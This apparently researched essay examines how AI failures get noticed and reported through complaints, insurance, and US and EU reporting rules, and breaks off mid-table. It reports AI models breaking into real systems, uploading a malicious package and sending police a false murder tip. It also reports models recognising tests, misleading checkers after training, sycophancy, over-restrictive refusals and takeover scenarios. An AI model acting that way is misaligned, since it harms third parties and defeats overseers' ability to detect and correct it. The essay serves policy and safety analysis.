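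A customer may also fail to notice bad work that someone else produced with AI. In 2025 the Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report that contained invented references and a false quotation from a court judgment. The government department published the report without noticing these errors. After a university researcher recognised that some of the references were false, Deloitte admitted using an AI model, corrected the report and refunded part of its fee. The contract gave the government a remedy only after an outsider had found the fault, and it put pressure on Deloitte rather than on the model's developer.

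### Lawsuits and insurance

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI published plans for better safeguards the same day and introduced parental controls about a month later. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, also faced lawsuits from bereaved families. In October 2025 it announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the cases.

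The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, but they were not the only pressure. Journalists were covering the deaths, American regulators had begun an inquiry into chatbots used as companions, and legislators were proposing new rules. OpenAI also said it had already been working on some of its safeguards. Lawyers, like the expert in the GM case, can obtain evidence that an ordinary customer can't, including internal messages about what a company knew. AI companies may write less down because they fear having to hand over such messages.

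Insurers could in theory charge more for riskier systems, which would put pressure on companies before anyone is hurt. But to set a fair price, an insurer has to estimate how often a system fails and how much each failure costs. This requires records of exposure, which are seldom available. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Standard wording for such exclusions became available in January 2026.

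Excluding AI from an insurance policy may make a business more cautious about using it, but it doesn't show the developer what to improve. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer a more promising kind of policy through Lloyd's of London. It pays for certain losses if an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start, so the insurer has to measure the tool's performance first. So far there is little public evidence that insurance has led a developer to change a model.

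### When customers want the riskier product

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 had given sycophantic answers less than half as often as GPT-4o. Many users still demanded GPT-4o back, and some compared losing it to losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI agreed to restore it for paying customers. A week later the company made GPT-5 warmer and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

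Some of these customers wanted GPT-4o back for reasons other than flattery. Some had built it into their work, others preferred its writing, and a fault on GPT-5's first day had made the new model seem less capable than it was. OpenAI also did not restore the version of GPT-4o it had withdrawn in April for extreme sycophancy. Exit and voice had both worked as Hirschman described, but they led OpenAI to bring back the riskier product. According to evidence from clinicians that OpenAI published that October, GPT-4o gave considerably more poor answers to people in distress than the updated GPT-5 did.

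OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. With hundreds of millions of users, that still meant hundreds of thousands of people. The number who complained in August 2025 did not show how many customers wanted the old model, let alone whether it was good for them.

Complaints about refusals are harder to interpret, because many refusals are justified. Someone who was refused help with harming a former partner may complain as angrily as someone whose chatbot wouldn't explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program, though only the second refusal is a failure. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said OpenAI now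 had better tools for managing the risk and would relax the restrictions in most cases.

A developer can't decide how strict a rule should be by counting complaints. Suppose a stricter rule produces 1,000 unnecessary refusals and prevents one serious injury. The developer might receive 50 complaints about the refusals, but no message about the injury that didn't happen. So it has to read a sample of the refused requests and decide which refusals were right.

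### Whether the market rewards dependable AI

Some people in the industry expect commercial demand to make AI safer. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, argued at a *Wired* event in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI because no customer asks for a less safe product. She compared publishing a model's weaknesses to a carmaker publishing its crash tests. Businesses have good reason to want dependable models, since a mistake can lose them money or customers. Cosgrove similarly argues that public trust has driven improvements in aviation more than fear of lawsuits has. His example is the British Comet, the first jet airliner in commercial service. It had a five-year lead over its competitors, but after several catastrophic accidents most of the sales went to American aircraft.

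The objection to this view is that markets reward only the qualities buyers notice. The Comet crashes were public, but GM's customers could not see that their airbags were disabled. The demand for GPT-4o shows that customers sometimes ask for the less safe product, even if they don't think of it that way.

Buyers often don't notice differences in reliability between AI systems, but they can detect more of them by testing. A hospital choosing between two systems that summarise medical records could have doctors check 500 summaries from each. If one system made serious errors in 6% of its summaries and the other in 2%, the doctors would find about 30 faulty summaries from the first and 10 from the second, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital could then buy the better system or, if it already used the worse one, require the developer to fix it before renewing the contract.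 Someone using a chatbot at home can't run such a test, so they are more likely to choose by price, speed and how pleasant the answers are.

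## Legal duties to monitor products and report incidents

Market pressure is weakest when customers can't see a fault, as with GM's disabled airbags. The law can partly make up for this by requiring companies to tell a regulator what they know. A reporting duty must specify who reports, what triggers a report, how soon it is due, who receives it, and who else may see it. The American rules for medical devices and cars differ on these points.

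| | Medical devices | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Manufacturers |
| Trigger | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again | A safety defect; also regular counts of injury claims, complaints and warranty repairs |
| Deadline | Usually 30 days for manufacturers and 10 working days for hospitals | Five working days for a defect; every three months for the counts |
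| Recipient | The FDA, though hospitals send most injury reports to the manufacturer | NHTSA |
| Who else sees it | Anyone, through a public database | Anyone, for defects and injury claims; NHTSA keeps the counts of complaints and warranty repairs confidential |

The device rules cover some near misses. When an infusion pump delivers a drug ten times too fast and a nurse stops it in time, the manufacturer must still report the malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Hospitals have to report only deaths and serious injuries.

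The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter more than its length. A device maker has 30 days to report an event, counted from when any of its employees learns of it. A carmaker has five days to report a safety defect, counted from when it determines that the defect exists, so it can gain time by continuing to debate whether there is one. American courts don't accept deliberate indecision as an excuse, but a regulator must first discover that the company was stalling.

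### Whether these duties led to earlier repairs

Congress added the duty to report regular counts for cars in 2000, after treads had peeled off Firestone tyres and more than 200 Americans had died. In 1998 an insurance analyst had told NHTSA about 21 such failures, but the agency did not open an investigation until 2000. Ford had meanwhile replaced the tyres in several other countries without telling NHTSA, so the new law also made companies report foreign recalls. Carmakers must send production figures with their counts, so NHTSA can compare rates as well as totals.

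The counts are useful only if they are complete and somebody examines them. Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury between 2003 and 2014, and in 2015 it paid $70 million in penalties for this and other reporting failures. The same year, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA did not check whether carmakers' data were complete and accurate. NHTSA had these counts when it decided not to investigate GM's airbags.

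Reports on medical devices have had clearer benefits. The FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009, when companies recalled pumps 87 times. From these reports, the FDA found that several manufacturers' pumps had similar design faults, including software errors and confusing screens. No manufacturer could have found this pattern from its own complaints, although the FDA needed years of reports to act on it. In 2010 it began to ask for more safety evidence before new pumps went on sale.

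A duty to report incidents is much less effective when the manufacturer decides that a complaint doesn't qualify. Philips sold breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea, and the foam lining in these machines could crumble into the air tube. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found in *Philips Kept Complaints About Dangerous Breathing Machines Secret While Company Profits Soared* (2023) that the company had withheld more than 3,700 complaints over 11 years. The FDA counted only 30 reports about the foam from Philips before April 2021. Philips recalled the machines that June, and more than 100,000 reports followed.

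These cases suggest that mandatory reports help most when a regulator compares several companies' products, and least when one company controls all the evidence. They don't show how much sooner the duty led to repairs on average, because nobody can observe when the same faults would have been repaired without it.

### Automated vehicles and AI medical devices

Since 2021 NHTSA has had an order requiring companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Under the order as amended in June 2025, they must report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone or sets off an airbag, within five days. They must report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000.

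Penalties for incomplete reports matter as much as deadlines. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, the part that revealed a software fault. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars the following month and later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

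The order covers only crashes, so it does not require a company to report that a robotaxi drove past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, however often this happens. Waymo's school bus recall came under the older duty to report safety defects.

The FDA applies its ordinary reporting rules to medical devices that contain AI. Its draft guidance of January 2025 also recommends, but does not require, that manufacturers plan how they will monitor an AI device's performance after release, since a device can become less accurate when patients or hospital equipment change. Manufacturers can repair a model faster if they ask the FDA to approve certain future updates in advance, along with the tests each update must pass. Many AI tools in hospitals, including most software that writes up appointments, are not legally medical devices, so their makers don't have to report errors such as leaving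 out a patient's allergy.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to look for failures and to report them. The first duty is set out in the current text of the European Commission's *Article 72*, which requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. "Providers" is the act's term for companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include AI for recruitment, education and credit decisions, and safety components of some products. The European Commission's *Recital 155* gives the official reasons for the rule, which include learning from experience and making corrections in time.

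The European Commission's *Article 73* sets deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for reporting incidents. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, the provider must tell the authorities beforehand. An AI developer should therefore save an exact copy of a faulty version before experimenting with changes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

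The following table compares the EU's duties with those of California and New York.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
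| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The same as in California | 72 hours | Applies from January 2027 |

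Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act apply from 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act to postpone the rules that define those systems and set requirements for them. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the definition takes effect, Articles 72 and 73 will probably have almost nothing to apply to.

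Even then, many older systems will be exempt. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a company can keep selling a type of system that was on the market before the relevant date, provided its design doesn't change. A significant change brings the system under the full rules. This exemption spares companies from redoing old paperwork, but it could discourage major repairs. If complaints show that a company's recruitment software needs a new model, installing one would subject the company to the act's full obligations, which it could avoid by keeping the old model.

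Companies also lack final guidance. The act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025, but it published only a draft, in late September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Guidance on monitoring is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. It will include a voluntary template, since the amendment removed the Commission's power to require a common one. Companies can therefore adapt their monitoring to their products, but regulators may find it harder to compare the results.

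The duty in Article 55 already applies, and the amendment did not change it, according to the National Law Review. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with a very large amount of computing power. The Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds specific deadlines, including five days to report a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights.

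Lawyers and advisers still disagree about which events the EU AI Act requires companies to report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the act required a report of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but that it may not cover future incidents. Hennis (2026) describes a report that the act may not have required in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. A company in doubt can file anyway, and the Commission has said that filing is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Regulators can also request information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

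### California and New York

California's SB 53 concerns disasters rather than everyday failures. Sidhu and colleagues set out its four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

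The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only the fourth kind of incident can be reportable before anyone is harmed. The first kind does not cover the theft of a model's weights until someone has been hurt, although a warning would be most useful before then.

SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, whereas most of the other duties rely on companies to report on themselves. New York's RAISE Act originally used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators later replaced this with California's definition, so developers can use one test for both states. New York's reporting deadline is still shorter.

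### Liability for software that its maker can still update

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives companies a stronger reason to act on failure reports, though it doesn't require them to report anything themselves. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, but still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. To make this easier, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

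Under the old law, a maker could usually escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it put the product on the market. This suited products such as kettles, which leave the maker's control when they leave the factory. The new directive removes that defence where the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that is still within the maker's control. If a company sells a heating controller with no defects in 2027, and its 2029 update makes the controller overheat and start a fire, the company is liable. It can also be liable if it learned of a dangerous security flaw and did not send out a fix.

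Complaints can also weaken a maker's defence that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. If the product is still under the maker's control, the relevant knowledge now includes knowledge gained after the sale. A developer could hardly rely on this defence after several customers had shown it how to reproduce the failure.

The directive will be less help to people harmed by bad advice. It covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, but it does not treat information as a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful answer is a software defect or only information. People can claim for lost data only if they did not use it for professional purposes, so a family could claim for deleted photographs but a company could not claim for its customer database.

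### The voluntary American commitments

The United States has no general federal law on reporting AI incidents. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

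These deadlines don't concern incidents after release. An auditor might check whether a company investigates its customers' complaints, and the January standards could require it to keep records of them. But a company could meet the deadlines without reporting any failures to a regulator or its customers.

### Who would hear about a deleted database

Suppose an AI programming agent deletes a small company's customer records after its user told it to change nothing. Staff recover most of the records from a backup. Nobody is injured, but the company loses about €20,000.

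| Rule | Must anyone report it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device rules | No | The agent is not a medical device |
| US crash-reporting order | No | No vehicle crashed |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | A general programming agent is not normally a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not | The loss is unlikely to count as serious harm to property |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Nobody was hurt, and the agent did not deceive its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk |
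| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Only if it counts as a severe security incident | The act is mainly about attacks and security flaws |
| EU data protection law | Possibly, within 72 hours | Losing personal records counts as a data breach, and the company must report it if people are at risk |
| White House commitments | No | Their deadlines do not cover incidents |

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report two kinds of event, which the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page describes as actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. If an attacker had used a flaw in the agent's software to make it delete the records, the maker would have to send a first warning within 24 hours. The maker may not have to tell anyone if the agent deleted them by mistake, without an attack.

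The most likely report would be from the agent's customer to a privacy authority, under data protection law. The authority would want to know whose records had disappeared, but would have little reason to ask why the agent had ignored its instructions or whether other customers had experienced the same failure.

### Whether to count near misses

A rule that requires reports only of actual harm can delay the first warning for a long time. Suppose one such database deletion in 1,000 seriously injures somebody, for instance because the database contained prescriptions. After 100 deletions, there is only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999^100) that a regulator has received any report. The chance reaches 50% only after about 700 deletions. A rule that also covered near misses could have given the regulator reports of all of the first 100.

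Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's definition of a serious incident, like the OECD's, depends mainly on harm that has happened. This makes it easier to apply than a definition that includes near misses, because a death or a power cut is usually recorded. To identify a near miss, somebody has to judge what might have happened, and almost any wrong answer from an AI system could hurt someone in some circumstances. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) discusses a case of AI misbehaviour that fell below the EU act's threshold and argues that reporting should begin earlier.

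The medical device rule on malfunctions is a workable compromise, but it may be harder to apply to AI agents. A pump maker knows that its pumps deliver drugs to patients, while the developer of a programming agent may not know whether a database holds prescriptions or something less critical, such as recipes. It might be easier to base the duty to report on what the agent did. A company could be required to report any irreversible action that its agent took and the user had forbidden, whatever the consequences.

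### The costs of wider duties

A broad reporting duty could produce more reports than anyone can read. If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 contains a reportable mistake, its developer would have to file 365,000 reports a year. That is about a third of the yearly number in the study of FDA device reports from 2019 to 2022. Sending counts instead, as carmakers do, would reduce the burden. A developer could report each severe failure individually and send quarterly totals for the rest, along with the total number of conversations or tool calls. The regulator could then calculate failure rates, which it can't do from Article 73 reports alone.

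Companies may also report defensively. If the penalty for missing an incident is high and filing is free, lawyers will advise reporting everything, and the important cases will be harder to find. A company may instead avoid looking for failures, because most reporting deadlines start only when it learns of one. A duty to monitor, such as the one in Article 72, makes not looking harder to defend, so the EU should enforce the monitoring and reporting duties together.

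Companies may report less candidly if their reports will be made public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, though from 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries. But secrecy can mislead the people who most need the information. Kaiser Health News found in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* (2019) that the FDA had let some manufacturers send summaries of known problems to a database the public could not see. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports about surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. Surgeons who consulted the public figures would have thought the staplers much safer than they were. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the data.

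The summaries were a reasonable way to save work, and the FDA could have published the totals all along. AI regulators could publish the number and type of failures for each product while withholding customers' conversations and details that would help an attacker. Someone also needs the power to act on the reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harm from AI and suggests that existing regulators could handle many of the risks it reveals. A medical regulator could then follow up wrong doses and a financial regulator could follow up wrong payments, even if the same model had caused both. The developer would still have to connect the two kinds of failure unless the regulators shared their reports with each other.

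## AI failures that customers do not catch

AI developers have some advantages over the makers of kettles and cars. They can log what a model read, wrote and did, so engineers can study a failure without relying on the customer's memory of it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can roll it back to an earlier version in about a day, and a repair reaches every customer at once, including people who would have ignored a recall letter.

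Logs also let an AI developer search past use for failures that nobody reported, whereas a carmaker could not re-examine every journey. In 2026 Anthropic learned that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests, and it eventually searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found no other case as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about.

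A developer can't roll back a model that people have downloaded to their own computers, and a search of transcripts can miss failures in the ones it leaves out. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a break-in from January because it left out a set of tests that also had internet access. The company found that case in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigator. No customers were involved in any of the four incidents, so none had complained.

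### Answers that users cannot judge

Someone who asks a chatbot about tax law often can't tell whether the answer is right, so a wrong answer is harder to notice than a kettle boiling dry. Training the model on people's ratings can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to questions about a long text, or computer programs it had written, before and after such training. After the training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs, although the model had not become better at either task. Some of its faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that the checkers wrote.

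The checkers had little time, and an expert with a free afternoon would have caught more. But most customers are more like the checkers, since they ask a chatbot to save time.

Customers can also miss a deliberate drop in quality. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited how much the model would help with developing advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reports that users could receive a weakened answer without notice, whereas the model's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology were visible. Anthropic estimated the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It had disclosed the limit in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, and critics objected. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic apologised within two days and made the limit visible, but kept it. Without the disclosure, a researcher who got a poor answer would probably have assumed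 the question was too hard for the model.

A developer can catch some of the failures that customers miss by paying specialists to check a random sample of answers in their own field. This is expensive, but it covers wrong answers that customers were satisfied with and so did not report.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Some failures harm people who have never used the product. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for tips about the murder. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. The website contained no description of the killer, according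 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
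| 8 October | Anthropic and the police meet | 82 |

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a rule requiring it to notify the police on the day it found out would have shortened the delay by only nine days. Checking the test's logs weekly would have shortened it by about two months.

The police could not have shortened the delay by complaining, because they did not know about the tip either. Their website had marked it as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The spam filter limited the harm, but it also hid the failure from the people most likely to object. Even a detective who had read the tip would have seen a vague message from an anonymous witness, with nothing to connect it to Anthropic. A camera can record the number plate of a Waymo car that passes a school bus,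 but an AI agent that fills in a web form usually leaves nothing to identify it. Requiring agents to identify themselves would give third parties somewhere to send a complaint.

Anthropic disclosed the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which Claude had exploited software flaws or avoided a fee. Anthropic judged that these had minimal impact, but other incidents did more damage. During one security test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the same model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations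 in nine of 43 runs in another set of tests, which the UK's AI Security Institute ran with internet access deliberately switched on.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an AI incident are often scattered among the developer, cloud providers and companies that build on the model, so no one organisation sees them all. If the harm is spread thinly over many people, detecting it may depend entirely on reports from those affected. But few of them will know that an AI system was involved, so most can't report the harm as an AI failure.

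### The same fault in every copy

A fault can reach every copy of a model at once, just as a repair can. This already happens with conventional software. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff at airlines and hospitals had to repair many of the machines by hand. Everybody noticed those crashes, but if a model used by thousands of companies starts to understate a particular drug's side effects, all of them will pass on the error while their products seem to be working.

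Shared faults also weaken the common safeguard of having one AI system check another. Suppose a clinic uses an AI model to calculate doses and a second copy to check them, and each copy gets 2% of the doses wrong. Both would fail on one dose in 2,500 (0.02 × 0.02) if their mistakes were independent, but on one in 50 if they always failed on the same doses. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together, so engineers can't simply multiply the agents' failure rates.

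A customer who doubts one chatbot's answer and asks another may get the same mistake again, even if a different company made the second chatbot, and decide there is nothing to report. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

### No fixed specification

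A complaint about a car can be checked against the car's specification, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list every use in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that safety standards call for a company to start by stating what its product is for and to consider foreseeable misuse. What an advanced model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect it to, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

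The false tip illustrates the problem. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive. These rules were sensible, but Anthropic acknowledged that they "did not rule out form submissions". An engineer who compared the log with the instructions might have found no violation, and would have recognized the failure only by already knowing that one shouldn't invent evidence about a murder.

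A longer list of prohibitions would still have gaps. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's. The description would cover which tools and targets the agent may use, which actions need a person's approval, and when it must stop. Software outside the model should enforce these limits. If the test had let the agent read any page but submit forms only on dummy websites, the tip would not have reached the police, even if nobody had thought about murder investigations in advance.

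Such limits don't help with the content of an answer, where most of a chatbot's failures occur. A developer's staff may disagree about whether a blunt reply to a grieving customer was a failure, and if they change their minds from one month to the next, the recorded failure rate will change too.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Manufacturers have sold products that behaved better in tests than in use. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce their pollution until it was over. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

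Anthropic used to test whether its models would commit blackmail or attempt murder in elaborate invented situations. It withheld the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that it seemed to be in a test. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model had probably also recognised tests without saying so, which made Anthropic doubt that the results represented real situations. A good score might have come from a model that generally behaves well or from one that behaved well because it recognised the test.

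The 2026 security incidents involved the opposite confusion. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic at first largely accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the company had relied too heavily on the model's account.

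Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They may therefore act harmfully less often in real use, or they may be just as capable of reasoning their way into the same mistake. Records of real use could help settle this, but only if they include similar situations, which Anthropic thinks will seldom arise.

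### Models with no outside customers

Developers also use models they have not released. One of the four incidents involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The model spent a long time checking whether it had reached the real internet, wrongly concluded that it had reached a complete replica, and broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic reran the task from earlier points, it usually continued the attack.

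Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been slowing some releases and giving some models to selected partners first. This protects the public from faults that the partners find, but it also means fewer people might notice a fault. Suppose 2,000 employees each use an internal model 50 times a day, for 100,000 sessions in total. A fault that appears once in a million sessions would occur about once every ten days, compared with ten times a day in a service with 10 million daily sessions. Employees also tend to use the model for similar work, much of it programming, and may hesitate to criticise a colleague's project.

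A model used only inside a company can still harm outsiders, as the break-ins show, so someone other than customers has to notice its failures. Anthropic has given METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and permission to interview employees about confidential matters. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can examine evidence that customers never see, but it is a small group reviewing past incidents and can't replace continuous monitoring.

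### The argument for releasing in steps

Although customers miss many failures, OpenAI argues for releasing models and learning from the results, an approach it calls iterative deployment. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" and said that gradual change gives people and governments time to adapt. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) adds that OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems rather than a single moment when AI becomes as capable as people. OpenAI thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

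As an argument about safety, this depends on four premises:

1. Dangerous kinds of failure appear early, in models too weak to do great harm.
2. Somebody notices them.
3. People survive the failures that happen before the repair.
4. The lessons carry over to stronger models.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if engineers can see a problem with AI and keep trying to fix it, they will probably succeed. He concludes that AI would cause a catastrophe mostly in cases where this process breaks down, and that safety researchers should concentrate on those cases.

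This reasoning is weakest where it assumes that a problem will be fixed once someone sees it. GM knew for years that its cars could stall, and people died before it made a cheap repair. An AI catastrophe could also begin with a known problem left unfixed, so improving ordinary feedback is still worthwhile. Wentworth's argument is more convincing as a warning that success with everyday faults is little evidence of success with the failures he has in mind.

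### Whether failures appear early and get noticed

Wentworth gives two familiar reasons why a dangerous failure might not appear early. AI might improve so quickly that nobody has time to study the intermediate models, or a model might conceal its aims until it was powerful enough to achieve them. In the second case, more releases would not expose the problem earlier, because every release before the last would look safe.

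So far the record mostly supports the first premise. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the behaviour behind the 2026 break-ins. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had searched for users' credentials without permission, and Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business. Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that a model had pursued a goal of its own or tried to escape oversight. This is reassuring about these models, but Anthropic would also have found no sign if a model had successfully hidden its aims.

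The second premise has held up less well. Anthropic discovered the January break-in about seven months late. In tests, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes helped with misuse when operating a computer's graphical interface, though it seldom or never did in ordinary conversation. The Decoder reports that the previous model, Opus 4.5, gave similar results in the same tests, so the weakness had gone unnoticed for a model generation.

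Wentworth also warns that developers may train a model until its problems are no longer visible, without removing them. Wen and colleagues' experiment is a small example, because the training made wrong answers harder to catch. Monitoring software can miss problems too. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it also took the model's claims about a simulation as true. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably. Detection has therefore improved since the incidents, at least for attacks that resemble them.

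### Whether people survive the failures

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the third premise in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). People often say that alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) has to work on the first critical try, because nobody would be left in a position to learn from a failure. Carlsmith ties this to the first time that AI systems could take control from humanity if they tried. He distinguishes four ways this could come about:

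| Type of advantage | What it means |
|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system could take over without help from other AI systems |
| Coordination | A group of AI systems could take over by working together |
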